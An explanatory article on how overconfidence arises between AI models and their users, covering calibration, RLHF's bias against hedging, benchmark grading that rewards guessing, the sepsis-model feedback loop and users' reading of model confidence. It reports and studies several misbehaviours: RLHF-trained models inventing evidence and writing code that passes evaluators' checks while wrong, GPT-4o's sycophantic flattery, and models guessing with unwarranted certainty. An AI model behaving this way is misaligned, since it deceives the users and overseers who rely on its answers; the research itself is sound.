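# How overconfidence arises between AI models and the people who use them

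## What overconfidence is, and when it belongs to the whole system

Overconfidence means being more certain than one's record justifies. Psychologists have measured it in people since at least the 1970s, and computer scientists measure it in AI models, whose stated probabilities are often higher than the share of answers they get right. People now make many decisions with a model's help, as when a radiologist reads a scan with a model's estimate beside it or a manager settles a plan after discussing it with a chatbot. Such a decision can carry more confidence than either the person or the model would show alone. It remains unclear how much of that extra confidence comes from the combination and how much is the model's own overconfidence passed on to someone who trusts it.

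### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Confidence is the probability that a person or a model assigns to an answer being right. People may state it outright or reveal it, say by skipping a second check. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Suppose someone answers ten questions, puts 90% on each answer, and gets seven right. Average confidence is 90%, accuracy is 70%, and overconfidence is the difference, 20 points. (Ten answers are too few to convict anybody. The same gap over a thousand would.)

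Calibration is stricter, because it requires confidence to match accuracy at every level. Of the answers a person gives with 70% confidence, 70% must be right, and the same applies at 60% or 95%. A person could always be right when she claims 60% confidence but be right only 60% of the time when she claims certainty. If she makes both claims equally often, her average confidence and her accuracy are both 80%, so her overconfidence is zero even though she is less accurate when she claims to be certain.

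Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. If seven of ten answers are right and all ten get 90% confidence, there is no discrimination. With 96% on each right answer and 76% on each wrong one, the average would still be 90% and the overconfidence still 20 points, but discrimination would be perfect. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Medical researchers use the same measure to test how well risk scores separate ill patients from healthy ones.

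### Three things that go by one name

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy complained that psychologists had used one word for three different errors. Overestimation is thinking too well of one's own performance, as when a student believes he got five of ten quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against others. For example, a student might think she got the best score in the class when half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate. When experimenters ask people for ranges that should contain the true answer 90% of the time, such as a range for the length of the Nile, the ranges contain it less than half the time.

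The first two can run in opposite directions. On hard tasks people overestimate their scores but rank themselves below others, and on easy tasks they do the reverse. Moore and Healy explain this without assuming vanity. People have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everyone else's, so they shift both guesses towards what they expected beforehand, and shift the guess about others more. Suppose a quiz-taker expected a score of 5, but the quiz is hard and everyone, including her, scores 3. She might guess 4 for herself and 4.5 for the rest. She has then overestimated her score and ranked herself too low, even though she reasoned sensibly from what she knew.

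Moore and Healy point out that measuring confidence answer by answer mixes overestimation with overprecision. Someone who is too sure she got a question right overrates her performance and is also too sure of a belief. This matters little for a single diagnosis, since the doctor only needs to know how likely the diagnosis is to be right. Difficulty is a bigger problem, because people overestimate their performance on hard cases even without AI. Anyone who attributes overestimation to the AI therefore has to compare cases of similar difficulty.

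A user can overrate herself without overrating the model, because her self-confidence (confidence in her own answer) is distinct from her trust in the model. The two can have opposite effects on how much she relies on its advice. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju with 249 people, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to rely too little on AI advice.

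### From label to record

A decision pipeline is the chain from training data and raters, through the model, the display and the user, to the decision and its recorded outcome. Researchers have analysed one such pipeline, in radiology, unusually closely. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists diagnose chest X-rays, sometimes with a model's predictions and sometimes without.

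The chain begins with labels. The model, CheXpert, learned from 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients, with labels for fourteen common findings. Given a new X-ray, it outputs a probability for each finding, and the display puts those figures in front of the radiologist along with the image. She may also have the patient's history and laboratory results, which the model never receives. She forms her own probability and decides whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. In a working hospital her report then enters the patient's record, and developers can draw on such records to train the next model. (A chatbot's pipeline has the same outline, except that its raters compare written answers and its display is usually fluent prose with no probability attached.)

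Reference answers in studies and follow-up tests in hospitals are both less reliable checks on accuracy than they look. Most chest findings have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer. That standard is reasonable, but an error that the five shared with the model would count as accuracy. In hospitals, patients mostly get follow-up tests when somebody suspects something, so a hospital finds out about its false alarms more readily than about the illnesses it missed.

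### When the excess belongs to the interaction

Overconfidence arises from the interaction if the final decision is more overconfident than each part measured alone, or if the excess disappears when someone removes one of the links between the parts. Each part must be measured on the same cases as the final decision, because the difficulty of the cases can itself change how much people overestimate their performance, as Moore and Healy's hard quizzes showed.

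Overconfidence that disappears when a link between model and user is cut did not necessarily come from their interaction. If a radiologist copies the figures of an overconfident model, hiding the figures removes her overconfidence, but the model was overconfident all along. A more informative test leaves the model's calibration unchanged and its output visible, while changing the evidence that model and user share, the path by which the user's notes return to the model as input, or the label that tells people an AI produced the output. Experimenters can change this label without changing the output.

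*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) formalizes such links by treating the AI system and each user as dynamical systems, each with an internal state $x$, an input $u$, an output $y$ and a random disturbance $w$. At each step, the state changes by $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t,w_t)$, and the output is $y_t=g(x_t,u_t,w_t)$. The AI's output is the user's input, and the user's output is the AI's next input. Cutting a link means holding one of those inputs fixed whatever the other side produces.

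None of this makes the system mysterious. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) quotes Herbert Simon's 1962 definition of a complex system, in which the whole exceeds its parts only in the practical sense that someone who knows the parts and how they interact may still find the whole hard to work out. The smallest example of an overconfident pipeline, though, is easy to work out.

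### Two calibrated sources that agree

Half the patients in a group have a certain condition. A model and a radiologist are each calibrated at 70%, meaning that 70% of the patients to whom either assigns a 70% chance of the condition have it. If both assign 70% to the same patient, what probability should the decision be based on?

If their evidence is independent (strictly, independent among the patients who have the condition and again among those who do not), the odds multiply. A probability of 70% is odds of 7 to 3, and

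$$\frac{7}{3}\times\frac{7}{3}=\frac{49}{9},$$

which is 49 chances in 58, or about 84.5%. If both took their 70% from the same shadow on the same film, the second opinion adds nothing and the answer deserves 70%. Counting patients makes this plainer. Let there be 200, of whom 100 have the condition, and let each source flag 70 of the ill and 30 of the healthy.

| Evidence | Ill patients both flag | Healthy patients both flag | Share of joint flags that are right | Confidence if odds are multiplied | Overconfidence |
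|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 49 | 9 | 84.5% | 84.5% | 0 |
| The same | 70 | 30 | 70% | 84.5% | 14.5 points |

In the bottom row, the decision is overconfident by 14.5 points, even though both sources are calibrated and multiplying odds is the correct rule for separate evidence. The decision meets both parts of the test because neither source is overconfident alone, and the overconfidence disappears when they use separate evidence, with no change to their calibration or to the rule.

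The multiplying rule has able defenders. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) set out a family of rules under which two people who report their probabilities to each other can both end up higher than either began. They call this synergy and argue that a rule is worse without it. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) builds on Dietrich's result that, for opinions about objective chances, the multiplying rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own, which is right unless one already had that evidence. In practice the overlap is usually partial, so the right figure lies somewhere between 70% and 84.5%, and the two reports alone are not enough to determine where. A user who always assumed complete overlap would be underconfident whenever the evidence was separate.

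Do professionals count evidence twice? In the radiology experiment the model and the radiologists looked at the same X-ray, and the radiologists knew that the model used nothing else. Agarwal and colleagues fitted their answers to an equation in logarithms of odds, where multiplying becomes adding:

$$\text{final log-odds}= b\times(\text{weight of the model's prediction})+d\times(\text{log-odds from one's own reading})$$

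An ideal reasoner has $b=d=1$ and asks how much the prediction adds to what she has already seen. In the version that fitted best, radiologists treated the prediction as separate evidence, with $b=0.26$ and $d=0.88$. They therefore made two errors: they ignored the overlap and gave the model too little weight. The second error offsets most of the first. In the example above, with wholly shared evidence, those weights give a probability of about 72% when it should be 70%.

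The double counting still led to errors. When the model gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimates after seeing it, although combining both sources correctly would have lowered them. Overall, seeing the predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate, even though the model alone was more accurate than 78% of them. These results all concern agreement with the expert panel. They are good evidence that skilled people treat shared evidence as separate, but only indirect evidence that doing so makes them overconfident.

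### Three routes and a simpler explanation

Counting evidence twice is one way a pipeline adds confidence without adding accuracy. Confidence can also pass from one stage to the next, as when a user sees certainty in a model's numbers or wording and adopts it. And outputs can feed back into the system when what the user then writes or does changes the model's later input, so that her own view returns to her as if it were new information. Kolt and colleagues give everyday examples of such feedback loops, including pricing algorithms that move the house prices they go on to predict and annotators who hand their labelling work to another AI model.

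Feedback and double counting can be hard to tell apart in a hospital. Many American hospitals use the Epic sepsis model, which scores inpatients every 20 minutes for their risk of sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) checked its scores over 77,582 hospitalizations. With every score up to discharge included, the AUROC was 0.87. With only the scores from before patients met the formal criteria for sepsis, it was 0.62. When the researchers also dropped scores that came after a doctor had shown suspicion of sepsis, such as by ordering a blood culture or antibiotics, it fell to 0.47, no better than chance. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said she and her colleagues suspected that some of the model's data encode the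 clinicians' own suspicion. If so, a doctor who orders a culture because she is worried may soon see a high score that partly reflects her order, and mistake it for an independent second opinion.

This is a practical example of cutting a link, with two reservations. Early scores are based on records with less information, so the returning suspicion may not explain the whole fall. Kamran and colleagues also measured the model's discrimination, not whether seeing a score made any doctor more confident.

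A simpler explanation than any of the three routes is that the user inherits the model's overconfidence by believing it. If a model gives 90% to answers that are right 70% of the time, and the user adopts its figures, the decision is overconfident by 20 points, the same as the model alone. Only overconfidence beyond those 20 points would come from the interaction. The two-source example proves that inheritance cannot explain every case, since the model there is not overconfident. For any actual decision, though, inheritance remains the first explanation to consider until somebody measures the model by itself. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a review that has not been peer-reviewed, argues instead that "artificial confidence" emerges between a motivated user and a responsive system, and that neither side can fully explain this certainty. That may be right, but a user's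 rising certainty would look the same if she had adopted it from the model.

People do not just copy an AI's confidence, which is a problem for the idea of pure inheritance. *Learning to Trust* (2026) reports that participants learned to correct for an AI's miscalibrated confidence, adjusting both their general trust in it and how strongly they responded to its stated confidence. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its title. Such learning depends on repeatedly seeing whether the AI was right. For example, a radiologist who wrongly clears a patient and never hears about that patient again does not get this feedback.

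## How training teaches models to sound certain

Developers train a language model in two main stages. They first train it to predict the next word in a huge body of text, which produces a base model. Then, in post-training, they adjust it to answer questions helpfully. The base model is often better calibrated than the post-trained model, so researchers looking for the source of models' overconfidence have concentrated on post-training.

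### What the base model starts with

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why prediction alone tends to produce calibrated probabilities. Next-word training gives the model a loss of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it assigned to the text that actually came next. Suppose one continuation follows a certain phrase 70% of the time. A model that gives it 70% has an average loss of 0.61, while a model that gives it 90% has an average loss of 0.76, because its loss is much larger when something else comes next. Exaggeration raises the loss, so training tends to remove it. The paper's proof covers only a weak form of calibration, at a single probability threshold. For fuller evidence, the paper reprints OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning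 and less closely afterwards.

A calibrated base model still makes mistakes. Birthdays follow no pattern, and if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. But it would spread its probability over many dates, so anyone who could see the probabilities would know it was guessing.

Researchers can measure a model's confidence from its internal probabilities, from a number it gives on request, or from its wording, and these measures can differ. Users normally see only the wording. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that reports 70% confidence on each of fifty questions and gets exactly 35 right, but words every answer as "The answer is X". Its numbers are perfectly calibrated, but a reader who goes by the wording will believe all fifty answers, 30% of which are wrong.

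### How a rater's taste becomes a reward

The best-known method of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It usually follows a round of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. Raters then see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices, developers train a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$ and treats the chance that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ as

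$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b)=\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When the reward model gives two answers equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being the one a rater prefers. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Being true raises an answer's score only to the extent that raters recognize true answers and prefer them.

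A dislike of hedging gets in when raters compare answers. Suppose they see the same answer with and without "I'm not certain, but", and pick the plain version 55% of the time. The reward model fits this with a gap of $\log(55/45)$, about 0.2 points. That looks harmless, but the last step can magnify it. Developers normally add a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, the highest-scoring model satisfies

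$$\frac{\text{new chance of plain}}{\text{new chance of hedged}}=\frac{\text{old chance of plain}}{\text{old chance of hedged}}\times e^{\,(r(\text{plain})-r(\text{hedged}))/\beta}.$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1, the last factor is about 7.4, so a model that used to hedge half its answers would now hedge about 12% of them, although the raters were nearly indifferent. (Real training stops short of this optimum, and raters respond to much else in an answer.)

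In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for a bias toward sounding certain in models from 2023 and earlier, and in the materials used to train them. In the GPT-3 family, the base and fine-tuned models hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the RLHF model expressed certainty more often than it hedged. The researchers also had an open reward model score answers to questions about capital cities, phrased with different degrees of certainty. On average, plain statements scored 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm 100% certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86.

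With the averages for plain and hedged answers, the formula above predicts that a rater would prefer the plain answer 99.7% of the time. The human preferences were much milder. In the comparisons used to train that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that annotators rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The annotators were therefore biased against hedging but did not favor emphasis. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the texts the annotators compared differed in many other ways, while the capital-city answers differed in little else. Still, the results are consistent with a process that turns a mild preference into a strong one.

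The annotators may also have had a good reason to reject hedged answers. Zhou and colleagues asked nine models multiple-choice questions, mostly with instructions to express certainty or doubt. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, while guessing would give 25%. An annotator who only wanted correct answers would therefore have rejected more of the hedged ones. (The models were also overconfident, since 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong.) Separating a dislike of hedging from a dislike of errors requires changing how confident an answer sounds while keeping the answer itself the same.

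### The same answer at two levels of confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour answers that express more confidence. They took pairs of answers, one that people had preferred and one they had rejected, and added a random confidence score to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, and so were equally accurate, the reward models consistently favoured the more confident copy, even if people had rejected that answer.

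They also compared two models before and after training on preferences, asking each to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. The ratings were spread out before the training and mostly near the top of the scale afterwards.

A model can state higher confidence without becoming worse calibrated if its accuracy also rises. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but their figures are mixed. They measure calibration with expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered school mathematics problems with written working, ordinary RLHF cut this error from 44 points to 26 as accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. On questions about common misconceptions, accuracy stayed near 41% and the error rose from 44 points to 47.

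RLHF is probably not the only source of the overconfidence either. Before RLHF, when the same model had to answer the mathematics problems without writing out its working, it was right only 12% of the time and its calibration error was already 86 points. It must have assigned near-certainty to almost every answer. After RLHF, the error was 88 points.

Leng and colleagues offer two remedies. One retrains the reward model so that it scores a preferred answer higher with high confidence and a rejected answer higher with low confidence. The other leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence $s$ (rescaled to run from 0 to 1), scores the bare answer as $\hat r$, compares that with a running average $\bar r$, and then pays

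$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5).$$

Suppose the average score is 1. An answer that scores 1.5 earns 1.9 if the model stated 90% confidence and 1.1 if it stated 10%. An answer that scores 0.5 earns 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.9 at 10%. Compared with ordinary RLHF, this method cut Llama 3's calibration error from 26 points to 15 on the mathematics problems where the model showed its working, and accuracy rose slightly. On the common-sense questions, which the model answered directly, the error fell from 17 points to 5.

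Discrimination improved much less. After either remedy, AUROC was mostly between 0.5 and 0.6, so the models' stated confidence was still a poor guide to which answers were wrong. More training might also expose a flaw in the formula. The reward is linear in $s$, so whenever the model's expected score is even slightly above average, stating complete confidence brings the highest expected reward.

A scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities has to be nonlinear in the stated probability. The Brier score, for example, gives a penalty of $(s-y)^2$, where $s$ is the model's stated probability of being right and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 70% chance of being right receives an average penalty of 0.21 if it states 70%, and 0.30 if it claims certainty. Using such a rule requires knowing which answers were right. Leng and colleagues avoid that requirement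 by using preferences in place of correctness, which works only as well as raters can tell good answers from bad.

### Wrong answers that persuade the people checking them

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could tell whether a model was right before and after RLHF trained it on human approval. The study used two small models. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students who could program had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

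For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model that imitated human judgements of similar arguments and another based on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For programming, an answer earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
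|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in the mix of questions cannot explain its figures. Evaluators also tried just as hard. The readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later one.

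After RLHF, errors in the models' answers were harder for evaluators to catch. The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but some of the earlier evidence was nonsensical, while evaluators found the later evidence convincing. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on a few tests they wrote themselves, and wrong programs now passed those tests. One such program passed all its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The program that the model wrote for the same problem before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

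Evaluators also became surer of wrong answers. On the reading task, they marked more wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence. Wen and colleagues warn against treating these ratings as probabilities, because the payment scheme discouraged people from choosing 50%.

When the researchers trained on actual correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often and its accuracy improved. The problem was the flawed reward, since reinforcement learning worked well with a good one. The experiments used models that are small by current standards, hurried evaluators, and a programming reward that deliberately copied weak checking. The Chatbot Arena result is harder to dismiss because developers widely use preferences of that kind.

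The evaluators became surer because the model had adapted to their methods of checking, which is an effect of the link between the model and the people who rate it. Inheritance is not a good description of this case, because the evaluators had no stated probability to copy.

### Why guessing pays

A dislike of hedging can explain why a model words an answer confidently. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models for why it guesses when it could say "I don't know". Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, so a model can expect a higher score from guessing whenever it has any chance of being right.

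They propose telling the model, in the question itself, to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p>t$. With $t=0.75$ an error costs 3 points. (The 2025 text prints 2 for this case, but the formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% likely to be right expects $0.8-0.2\times3=0.2$ points and should answer. At 70% it expects $0.7-0.3\times3=-0.2$ points and should abstain. Some national exams have long worked this way, including entrance exams in India and earlier versions of the American SAT.

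Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but under its rubric "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing invented details.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article that accompanied the paper, shows how this affects a ranking by comparing two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns below are derived from its figures.

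| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Right, of answers given | Score per 100 questions if an error costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 46% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24% | −51 |

The older o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the newer model. The newer model was much more cautious, but more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

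The grading argument explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. Many right-or-wrong tests would give "X, but I'm only 20% sure" the same mark as "X", and a guess that honestly states its uncertainty is not overconfident. Grading rewards a model for answering, and raters who dislike hedging reward it for leaving out the uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) connects the two, arguing that both reward models and benchmarks penalize abstention.

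OpenAI accepts that evaluations do not directly cause false answers, but says they motivate developers to build models that guess. This is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues did not test it. Testing it would mean changing how the main benchmarks are graded and seeing whether developers' models changed. A peer-reviewed version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in May 2026.

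### When users became the raters

In April 2025, OpenAI used ratings from its users to train an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users and flattered them regardless of the truth. It also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began restoring the old version three days later.

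In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that its reinforcement learning combines several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed the model's memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

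OpenAI's tests of the update before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had no measurement to weigh against the users' approval. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

As in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, approval was a poor guide to quality. These raters had an extra reason to misjudge answers, because the answers were often about their own plans and beliefs. A user who clicks thumbs-up because the model agreed with her makes the model more likely to agree in future, and its agreement can make her surer of a belief without giving her any new evidence.

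OpenAI published no measurements of how much the clicks contributed, so its explanation remains a reasonable guess by the people best placed to make one. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for delay. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the days after the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is still a measure of what users like.

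### How far the problem persists

People and AI models both overestimated their scores beforehand in a study by Trent Cash, Danny Oppenheimer and colleagues, which Bittel describes in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an article for Carnegie Mellon University. People and four models answered the same trivia questions, predicted the same American football games and Academy Awards, and identified the same hand-drawn sketches. The two groups performed about equally well overall.

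People and models differed in metacognition, the ability to judge one's own knowledge and performance. People lowered their estimates after doing a task. In Cash's illustration, someone who expected 18 right answers and got 15 would afterwards guess about 16. The models did not lower theirs, and if anything became more overconfident. On average, Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify 10.03 of 20 sketches, identified 0.93, and then estimated that it had identified 14.40.

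People also overestimate themselves on hard tasks, and the sketches were very hard for Gemini, so difficulty may partly explain its first overestimate. It does not explain why Gemini's estimate rose after it performed so poorly. Sonnet was less overconfident than the other models. The researchers collected their data over two years, so many of the models are now old. Oppenheimer expected a chatbot to be well calibrated on questions it can look up, such as the population of London.

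Figures for newer models suggest uneven progress. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it fails to answer correctly. The rate in 2026 was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to Live in the Future, a secondary website whose numbers deserve some caution. The site also gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57%, which would mean that it answered about 94% of the questions and got roughly two in five of those answers wrong.

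The three models had similar scores for general ability, between 57 and 60 on the same firm's index. The wide spread in how readily they guessed suggests that guessing depends heavily on how developers train a model, and that more capable models will not necessarily guess less. The rate does not fully measure calibration, since it leaves out how much confidence a model would have expressed. Smaller models have the problem as well. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (September 2026) examines ten open models from five families to investigate why language models answer instead of abstaining.

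Developers can train a model to abstain more often. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adds a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. If a right answer earns 1, an error earns 0 and an abstention earns $a$, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above $a$. The reward therefore has the same effect as a penalty of $a/(1-a)$ for errors. In the paper's experiments, moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. Training on examples of abstention before the reinforcement learning also helped, if the researchers did it carefully.

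Basing the reward on a checked answer avoids the raters' bias. This suits mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. But many people ask chatbots whether a business plan is sound or whether they were right in a quarrel, and no program can check those answers. For such questions, developers still depend largely on human preferences or on models that imitate them, so the bias against hedging can return.

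## How users read a model's confidence and take it on as their own

Chatbots usually answer questions in assured prose, without giving a probability. Users have to guess from the wording how likely an answer is to be right, and that guess affects how confident they feel in their next decision. They may misjudge how reliable the model is. They may also judge its reliability correctly but become overconfident in themselves, because they apply the confidence justified by the model's record to their own answers.

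### What readers can tell from an answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how closely people's confidence in a model's answers matches the model's own. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects from high-school physics to professional exams, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions. For the multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence was the probability it assigned to the letter it chose. For the trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". Each of the 301 participants then saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, but not the model's confidence, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

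The calibration gap is the difference between how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy and how closely readers' confidence in its answers matches that accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how well readers' confidence does.

| Model | Questions | Answers right | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, readers' confidence |
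|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Short trivia | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers' discrimination was only slightly better than guessing, and their calibration was also poor. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, their calibration error was about 29 points, and on the multiple-choice questions most of the error came from believing the models too readily. Readers who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% discriminated only slightly better than the rest (0.60 against 0.58), and the difference could be due to chance.

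The choice of questions may explain part of the calibration gap. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that spread the model's confidence fairly evenly from low to high, so the set contained far more low-confidence answers than a normal one. A reader who knew roughly how often these models are usually right would have overestimated their accuracy on this set. The choice of questions cannot explain the discrimination gap, because AUROC does not depend on the average level of confidence.

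The training on human preferences described earlier is one likely reason why a model's text leaves out the uncertainty in its probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues also suspect that once a model has committed to an answer, it writes whatever fits that answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports something similar for stated confidence. Models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in one presented as the user's, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were only trying to please the user.

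### Longer answers and better-matched ones

In a second set of experiments, with 179 of the participants, the researchers varied whether the model's answer was worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and whether it came with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations were typically 115 words and the short ones 34. Different people saw the same question with different versions of the answer, so the researchers could separate the effect of the version from that of the question.

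People followed the wording, as one would hope. They also trusted a short explanation more than a bare statement, and a long one more than a short one. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence that there was no real difference. So a hundred words of argument raised confidence and left discrimination where it was. (Most participants knew little about the subjects. An expert might have spotted a mistake in the longer version.)

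The researchers then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They reused the judgements they had already collected, keeping only those where "not sure" had happened to accompany low internal confidence, "somewhat sure" medium, and "sure" high. In this selection, readers were better calibrated than with the ordinary explanations, and for all three models they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The simulation may understate the benefit, because its participants had also seen plenty of mismatched wording and had no reason to learn that "not sure" meant anything.

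Their decisions did not improve, though. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after reading the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Recognizing a doubtful answer helps only if people have another source to consult, and these participants had none.

Under the test for an interaction effect, these results suggest that excess confidence arises between the model and the reader. Readers' confidence was worse calibrated than the model's internal probabilities, and changing the words around an answer reduced the excess while the answer and those probabilities stayed the same. However, this conclusion depends on what counts as the model. If the model's confidence is the confidence its prose conveys, then the model was overconfident and readers believed it.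 The distinction matters little to someone who sees only the prose, but a developer can act on it because the model already contains the better-calibrated probabilities.

### When the model's confidence is on display

Some systems avoid the guesswork by displaying a score or a label beside each answer. In Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues' *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They answered alone, then saw advice from what they took to be an AI, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the advice so that half of it was right. (People in a pilot study had solved about 26% of the puzzles.)

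On eight puzzles, the confidence label was helpful, showing high confidence when the advice was right and low confidence when it was wrong. People's accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 points after they saw the advice. On seven puzzles the labels were reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The study calls the two sets calibrated and miscalibrated, but it varied something closer to discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right advice from wrong. A calibrated adviser would still be wrong in some high-confidence cases, whereas the adviser on the helpful puzzles was right in all of them.

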